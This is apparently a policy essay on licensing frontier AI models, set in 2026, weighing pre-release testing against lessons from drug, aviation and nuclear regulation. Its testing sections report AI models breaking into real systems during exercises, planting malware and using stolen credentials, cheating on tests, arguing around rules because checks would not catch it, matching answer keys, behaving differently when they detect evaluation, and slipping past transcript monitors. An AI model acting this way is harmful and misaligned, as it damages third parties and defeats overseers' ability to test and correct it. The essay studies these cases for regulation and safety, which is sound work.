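They could do this because they had drillers' records to judge them by. An insurer pricing a reactor meltdown has as little data as the regulator, and it can't pay for the whole loss. In the 1980s American law required about $660 million of cover for damage outside a nuclear plant, partly from private insurers and partly from charges on reactor owners after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that raising those charges would give owners more reason to install safety systems. The Japanese government later put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥21 trillion, or nearly $200 billion, and $660 million would have covered well under 1% of that.

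Liability and insurance are therefore strong alternatives to licensing as explanations for safer devices and cleaner drilling. They explain the rarity of meltdowns much less well, although owners' fear of losing an expensive plant may still contribute a good deal to it.

### The range of efficacy

The plausible effectiveness of licensing ranges from almost nothing, against the Fukushima tsunami and the dangers of MCAS, to close to 100% against fast-acting poisons. The estimates for new high-risk devices, small aircraft and nuclear regulation as a whole fall in between, and each spans a wide range.

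The range of efficacy extends well below zero. Rogers's results for devices that lost both their review and their legal defense imply that reports of hospitalizations were about 2.5 to 3.5 times as high with both in place as without them. The legal defense probably caused the increase, and the review itself probably had no effect.

Averaging these results would give a figure of perhaps 40% or 50%, which wouldn't describe any of the cases. Some of the studies measure the effect of having a license, others measure the effect of making one stricter, and most count ordinary accidents. None directly measures how much a license reduces the rate of catastrophes that no affordable test can reveal. For that kind of hazard, the evidence is compatible with an efficacy near zero, and also with a substantial one if the license forces companies to report near misses and act on them. The break-even probability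 is nine times as high at an efficacy of 10% as at 90%, so an argument for or against a license that holds at only one end of that range depends on an assumption about efficacy that these studies can't support.

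## Frontier AI licensing in 2026

As of December 2026, no American law requires a license for a frontier model, but developers have good reason to get the government's agreement before a major release. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls that took two Anthropic models off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Several bills in Congress would write government reviews of models into law. The bills differ most in whether a model stays off the market while the government is unsure about it, and none does much about foreign, downloadable or stolen models.

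### Early proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) then described how a government could require a license to deploy a model, similar to drug approval, or a license to develop one. A development license would also cover dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where lighter regulation would not be enough.

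Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. An approved drug remains the same molecule at the same dose, but a developer can retrain a model and customers can connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say exactly what the regulator approved. The FAA had a similar problem in deciding which changes to the 737 were significant. Drug trials also look for harms that researchers can mostly list in advance, while nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do, let alone the probabilities. A drug's side effects mostly harm the patients who take it, whereas if a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have used the model.

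They still thought parts of the approach could be saved. Regulators could use lighter AI regulation to learn what to look for, and better tests could make an approval requirement more workable later.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed an approval process for the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before a large training run and another before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterward. There is no model to test at the first approval, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans and security. The paper lists obstacles, including companies that deploy without permission and the difficulty of running reliable experiments on models.

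In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make the largest developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill did not become law.

### What the government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the news led President Trump to issue an executive order on June 2. The order called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. It specified that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

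Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, and Anthropic presumably had no quick way to exclude them from a service open to everyone. Public access to Fable had returned by November 9, when Anthropic released new versions of both (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new versions share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and only approved organizations can use Mythos. A regulator would have to decide whether to treat Fable and Mythos as one product or two.

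On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The FDA usually allows itself 10 months to review a new drug, whereas the limited preview had lasted 12 days. A preview that short could reveal a danger that shows up quickly in ordinary use, but it would probably miss a slow or rare one.

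In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. On September 29 developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor can give the government information it would otherwise lack, but the accord does not require a company to wait for permission.

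Very little is public about which hazards these reviews found. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities two months before the export controls, so the government was responding to a known danger. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what the government tested in GPT-5.6 or whether it asked for any changes.

About two weeks after the GPT-5.6 approval, House members responded to a hack by a rogue OpenAI model with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted Congress to add rules on containing models after what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Rep. Sara Jacobs later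 complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A review before public release does not prevent a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it.

### Is this already a license?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. It argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The administration describes its framework as voluntary. Read literally, the June order is consistent with the export controls, because the disclaimer limits only what one section authorizes.

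The think tank's description seems mostly right. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to wait, and it launched broadly after the government agreed. But no rule requires the next developer to wait. There are also no public standards like those that lead drug companies to run extensive trials before they apply. Developers may know what the secret framework requires, but independent researchers can't check whether it covers the right dangers.

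### Four proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modeled on the FAA. Anthropic had previously supported disclosure laws, partly because rules written too early might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Amodei now wanted mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes.

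Three bills in Congress have a similar structure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

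| Proposal | Who tests | Internal deployment | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes | Not singled out | The government, for four kinds of risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluators | Approval applies to release | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests come first, as for public release | The Commerce Secretary |
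| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluators | Risk reports and emergency orders, in the July version | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues count only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before each release. This requirement matters most when evaluators are unsure, as the FDA was about thalidomide and the FAA was about the 737 MAX after the first crash. A model that needs approval stays off the market until evaluators approve it, whereas under an emergency power to block models, it is released unless officials can justify stopping it.

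A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how much the burden of proof can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list omits automated research, the fourth risk Amodei raised in June. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented policies the company had advocated since June.

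Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The criticism is fair, since few of the hazards in the earlier cases would have looked imminent before the accident. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

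The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest toward continuing oversight, which seems to have done more for reactor safety than the review before startup did. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, much like the NRC's resident inspectors, and test models before the companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them another reason to be careful, but no added reason to guard against losses larger than they could pay.

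But most of these duties would begin only 18 months after the bill became law, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, most duties would start in July 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was somewhat faster, giving the government 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

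The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Isakov and colleagues recommended weighing drugs' benefits and risks in a similar way. They had data on how often drugs fail and how much harm diseases do, but evaluators of a frontier model would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

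### Private evaluators

The July FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators instead of the models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this choice by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet, so a government agency couldn't run them, and that private evaluators would develop competing methods. If the tests don't exist yet, that is also a problem for any license that depends on passing them.

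Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects competition to produce rigorous work, because developers will avoid evaluators known for being slow or incompetent. It adds that the Commerce Department can revoke the license of an evaluator that does shoddy work. The threat of revocation is real under the July text, because an evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

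The first incentive is more worrying because a developer that chooses its evaluator may prefer a quick one either for its efficiency or because it asks fewer questions. European device makers also chose and paid their reviewers, and their new high-risk devices had more safety problems than those approved first in the United States. The bill tries to limit this incentive with rules on conflicts of interest and funding. It would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the evaluators remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

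Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but the agency has to attract people who understand the models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill did little to set up the office that would run the system. Boeing reviewed so much of the MAX itself partly because the FAA was short of specialists.

### Models the proposals don't reach

Coverage is the share of relevant models that must be licensed. An American license can cover a foreign model when a company sells access to it in the United States. But it can't stop a Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, from training a model at home and publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers. Congress could forbid American companies to use the model, but criminals could ignore the ban and foreign governments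 would not be bound by it.

If an American company publishes a model's weights, a license can control the model only at the moment of release. A later order to suspend the model would not delete the copies, so the government could not withdraw it like a drug or ground it like an aircraft. The July FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

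Someone who steals the weights skips the review. Amodei's plan would require strong security and regular tests in which people try to break into the developer's systems. The July FRONTIER Act would make developers describe their protections against theft and report any theft to the government. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. Good security could prevent a theft, but prompt reporting would only help the government prepare for the consequences. A license that covers only release does neither, which is an argument for regulating development too.

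The July text also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and lets the government raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods allow a company to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the government would need a new law to cover that model.

The other gap comes from the revenue thresholds. A developer counts as "large" only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years as well as at least $1 billion in spending on AI. Independent assessments apply only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company that spent $20 billion on a model, used it only internally and sold nothing could therefore avoid these requirements, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from development and internal use.

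### Arbitrary power

A president who can decide which models companies may release can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress notes that when the administration imposed the export controls, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank warns that under a secret system, the government could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company's release while a competitor the president favors goes ahead. It does not claim that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

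Supporters of a license can reply that this is mainly an objection to the present arrangement. A statute could require the government to publish its standards and give reasons for each decision. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Amodei would limit the power to four risks and add protections against favoritism. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

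These protections can weaken the license if they require strong evidence before the government can act. Anthropic's draft limits officials' discretion by requiring an imminent risk, but this also prevents them from acting on reasonable doubts. A better compromise may be to let the government pause a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence, and require it to convince a judge to extend the pause. This would limit how long an abusive order could harm the company.

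State laws provide another check, because a developer on good terms with the White House may still have to meet California's requirements. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state laws on the subjects it covered, and a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three current bills would block stronger state laws.

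### Entrenching the largest companies

Many people were suspicious when Altman asked for licensing in 2023, because a license can protect established companies from new competitors. A large developer can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, but a startup can't and may run out of money while waiting for approval. Strict approval does seem to reduce choice, as it did with stents. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the audits in the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, and that critics said the draft favored a few giant firms.

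The bill's supporters answer that it covers only the largest companies. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that the bill targets a handful of companies and that startups would remain free to innovate. This is largely convincing for the independent assessments, given the thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. All developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model's risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but that is much cheaper than an outside assessment.

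Exempting smaller companies is safe only while dangerous models are too expensive for them to build. If training gets cheaper, Congress will have to choose between leaving some dangerous models unlicensed and requiring licenses from companies that can hardly afford them. The government could reduce the expense by paying for the tests, as it pays for workplace inspections, but small developers would still lose time waiting for the results.

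## What tests before deployment reveal about a frontier model

Pre-release tests show fairly well whether a frontier model has dangerous knowledge or hacking skill. They give weaker evidence about whether its safeguards will withstand attackers, and weaker evidence still about harmful behavior that may not appear in a test. In 2026, Anthropic's pre-release tests missed serious misbehavior that the company could easily reproduce once it knew what to look for. The misbehavior happened during testing, so a license to release the models would have come too late to prevent it.

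### Dangerous skills

To find out whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, testers give it such tasks, or harmless versions of them, and see whether it succeeds. For hacking tests, developers normally turn off the safeguards that block misuse. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model had the strongest hacking skills of any that Anthropic had released, so the company put extra safeguards on the public version. A licensing authority could make the same kind of decision from the same results.

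A model that passes a test has shown it can do the task, but one that fails may still be able to, because the testers may not have given it the right tools or instructions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that rates AI models by their time horizon, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that skills are also becoming harder to measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

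At that pace the time horizon rises eightfold in a year, for example from one-day tasks to eight-day tasks. METR grades a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so it would have to time experts on eight-day tasks, which would be slow and expensive. A year later the tasks would have to last 64 days.

It is even harder to test models on work that a person has to judge. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This result is mildly reassuring about automated AI research, one of the four risks that Amodei wants the government to test for. But testers must rely on expert opinion to tell when models become able to do such work.

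Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whose launch OpenAI limited in June at the government's request, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. When METR counted these attempts as failures, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

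METR considered none of these figures reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A regulator in that position would depend partly on the applicant's evidence, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

Testers want to know how well a model can perform dangerous tasks at its best, since even one working recipe for a weapon is dangerous. When they test for safe behavior, they need to know how badly the model can perform, which an average score can hide. A model that behaves well in 97% of tries has only about an 86% chance of behaving well five times in a row if its failures are independent, and a model in wide use gets far more than five tries.

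### Safeguards that nobody has broken yet

A developer can release a model with dangerous skills if its safeguards keep the public from using those skills. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards as of June 2026, which passed questions on certain topics to a less capable model. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic admitted they would sometimes block harmless requests.

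Testers check safeguards by attacking them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards and gives access to the most dangerous help. This result is even harder to interpret than a reactor fleet's record of no meltdowns, because attackers learn from each other and keep trying.

Suppose each serious attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness in a model's safeguards. Testers who make 200 attempts before release have an 18% chance of finding it. If people make 10,000 attempts after release, someone will almost certainly find it. So skilled and honest testers could still approve safeguards that fail within weeks.

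If the developer runs the model on its own computers and notices an attack, it can often fix the safeguard that failed. In that respect, a bad safeguard is more like a drug's side effect than a flaw in a reactor's foundations. But the first person to break the safeguard might get help with a pathogen in a single conversation, and fixing the safeguard afterward would not undo that help.

### Behavior that tests don't bring out

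Anthropic reported four incidents in July and September 2026 in which its models broke into real organizations' computer systems during hacking exercises. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the exercises connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organizations affected in the first three incidents had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

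Anthropic at first thought the models had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation. In its fuller assessment in September, it concluded that Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that its targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

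Anthropic had not detected misbehavior this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that gave the model mixed signals about whether the situation was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. When it built a simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

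These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation is meant to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did, and found no other incident as bad as the four. The behavior was therefore extremely rare overall but common in one unusual situation. A reviewer who didn't think of that situation could have run many other tests without seeing the behavior, much as ordinary reactor inspections would not have tested whether Fukushima could withstand a 15-meter wave.

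Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practiced accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on tests of its behavior, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake. A licensing authority looking at the same scores would probably have approved the release too.

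Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes such scores harder to trust. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to judge whether this awareness affected its behavior. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audits. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

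The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters because awareness can do either. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Awareness of that kind makes a model look worse in tests than it would in real use. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error for a license.

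The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. The safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model may have been less aware of being tested, or may have been aware without writing it down.

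GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior somewhat reassured METR, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had found and reported it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too, and said that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults. This seems right, but it poses a problem for licensing, because an authority that approved only models with clean reports would reward developers for removing the visible faults whether or not they fixed the cause.

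Training may have the same effect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule in about 2% of episodes late in its training. Its most common justification was that the tests would not check for the violation. In other cases it decided on one answer but gave another that it expected to match the answer key. This did not become more common as training went on, which suggests training was not directly rewarding it. But if a developer keeps training a model until it passes the licensing test, the result may partly measure how well the model has learned to give the answers the tester wants.

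The evidence so far shows models pursuing ordinary tasks recklessly, a fault that testers can reproduce. It does not show that current models have hidden long-term goals. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight.

### Harm before release

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. On July 18, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

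Anthropic itself discovered the false homicide tip on September 28, which was 72 days after the model sent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In another case, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Mythos 5 got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

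The police tip is weak evidence about harm before release, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 and a release license would already have covered it. The break-ins are much better evidence, because all four happened in exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. One break-in, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

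A government could require permission before internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act draft would. But someone has to run a model to test it, so even that rule would not cover the tests. Drug law had a similar gap until 1962, when Congress gave the FDA authority over human trials.

The equivalent for AI would be rules on how developers and their contractors isolate a model during testing. Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking a network connection is also much easier than checking a model's motives, so enforcing isolation rules may be one of the more useful things a regulator could do.

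### What a passing grade is worth

Suppose 10% of the models that developers submit are dangerous. The review catches 60% of these and wrongly fails 10% of the safe models. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 850 models pass, and a model that passes still has a 40 in 850 chance of being dangerous, or about 4.7%.

In general, if q is the share of models that are dangerous, d the detection rate and w the share of safe models that wrongly fail,

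Chance that a passing model is dangerous = q × (1 − d) ÷ [q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × (1 − w)]

Changing only the detection rate gives:

| Detection rate | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 70 | 8.0% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.7% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

If the review detects 10% of dangerous models, it is useless, because it fails safe models just as often. If it detects 60%, a pass cuts the probability that a model is dangerous by about half. The result also depends on the share of submitted models that are dangerous. If half were dangerous, 31% of those that passed a review with a 60% detection rate would be dangerous.

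Failing grades would also be controversial. In the original example, 90 of the 150 models that fail are safe, so a developer that appealed would usually be right.

Evaluation awareness can cause the review to miss more dangerous models while the industry appears safer. Suppose half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well in it. The detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 8%. The number of models that fail also drops, from 150 to 120 of the 1,000, which the authority could easily mistake for progress.

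A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If two tests each detect 60% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous. But if the same models recognize both tests, the second adds almost nothing, just as a second diesel generator adds little protection against a flood that disables both.

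Nobody knows how often tests detect a model's harmful goals. Researchers can estimate this by deliberately making a badly behaved model and checking whether their tests catch it. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit loopholes in its tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face attack. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

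At that rate, ten runs would catch it 99% of the time. But Anthropic built the simulation after the real attack, so it already knew what to test. The experiment doesn't show how often a review would find a danger that nobody had seen, or one that disappeared whenever the model recognized a test.

### Evidence beyond a single test

Optimists can fairly reply that a license does not have to depend on one round of testing. Drug and aircraft regulators keep collecting evidence after approval, and AI developers can observe their models in far more detail than a drug company can observe its patients.

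Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing, so that testers don't have to rely on what it writes. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from this research, and testers who read only the model's written reasoning would probably have missed some of the cases behind it. Anthropic also used interpretability to investigate the Mythos 5 break-in, where it "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Such evidence is useful to an investigator, but it is far too unreliable to pass or fail a model.

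Staged release gives a model to a few users first. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access. Staged release limits misuse while the developer learns about the model, but there is little public evidence of how many dangers it has revealed. It also wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during testing.

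OpenAI gets some of the benefit of a staged release before releasing a new model by giving it real tasks that people had given an older one. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The method works for faults that common, but for a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, the rule of three implies that OpenAI would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

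Monitoring software can check a model's actions in real use, so it doesn't need to predict them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in the break-ins. It also tried three other monitors on the records of the first three incidents:

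| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against misuse for hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter for risky actions by coding agents | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Later review of transcripts | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

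The transcript review missed the worst incident because it relied on Mythos 5's written claim that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. The hacking filter did best, but Anthropic doesn't use it in legitimate hacking exercises because it would block them. These results are encouraging, though Anthropic already knew what had happened in each case. A fair test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen.

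Incident reports have already led to better tests and training. Anthropic added the missing kind of exercise to its pre-release tests. It also trained another version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning in simulated tasks, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released version. Reactors and airliners became safer through the same kind of learning, which depends on the first incidents being survivable.

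Outsiders need enough access to check such reports. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for at least eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions.

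A license could require developers to share all of this evidence confidentially with a regulator. The regulator could compare test results with incidents during internal use, and require further tests when the two did not match. Developers would still have to find the incidents, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January.

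## Estimating the share of catastrophe risk a license could remove

A license that applied only to the release of frontier models might remove about 15% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A weak one might remove 5%, and a stronger one that also covered internal deployment might remove almost 30%. Nobody has measured these effects, and most of the inputs to the estimates are guesses. Writing the inputs down shows which guesses matter most and what someone has to believe to expect a much larger or smaller effect.

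### Splitting the risk into paths

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and a license would affect some much more than others. A criminal might use a released model to make a pathogen, or a model might escape while its developer was using it privately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a similar split for studying the risk itself. Researchers can't experiment on human extinction, but they can test narrower questions, such as how well an organization's safeguards work under pressure. The paper warns that results from current systems may not apply to more capable ones.

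For each path to catastrophe,

Share of total risk removed = w × c × [1 − (1 − d × a) × (1 − g)]

- w is the path's share of the total risk.
- c is coverage, the share of the path that the license reaches.
- d is the detection rate.
- a is the chance that detecting a danger leads to an effective fix or a halt.
- g is the reduction in risk from standards that developers adopt in order to qualify.

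Adding up the paths gives the license's efficacy.

The part in square brackets combines the two ways a license helps. If standards cut a risk by 20%, 80% of it remains. If the review then stops half of that, 40% of the original risk remains, so the license has removed 60%.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that misuse of released models accounts for 30% of the total risk, loss of control after release for 20%, and harm from developers' internal use for 30%. The other 20% comes from models outside the regime, such as foreign or stolen ones.

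The first example is a license that covers only releases and reaches 90% of the risk on those two paths. In this example, tests detect 60% of the misuse dangers and 30% of the loss-of-control dangers, 70% of detections lead to an effective fix or a halt, and developers adopt no new standards. The license would then remove 30% × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 11.3% of the total risk through the misuse path and 20% × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 3.8% through the loss-of-control path, or about 15% in total.

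The table compares this license with four others. Each number is a percentage of the total risk.

| License | Misuse | Loss of control after release | Internal use | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review of releases | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 |
| Review of releases | 11.3 | 3.8 | 0 | 15 |
| Review of releases and internal use | 11.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 19 |
| The same, with better tests | 11.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 28 |
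| The same, with standards instead of better tests | 14.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 29 |

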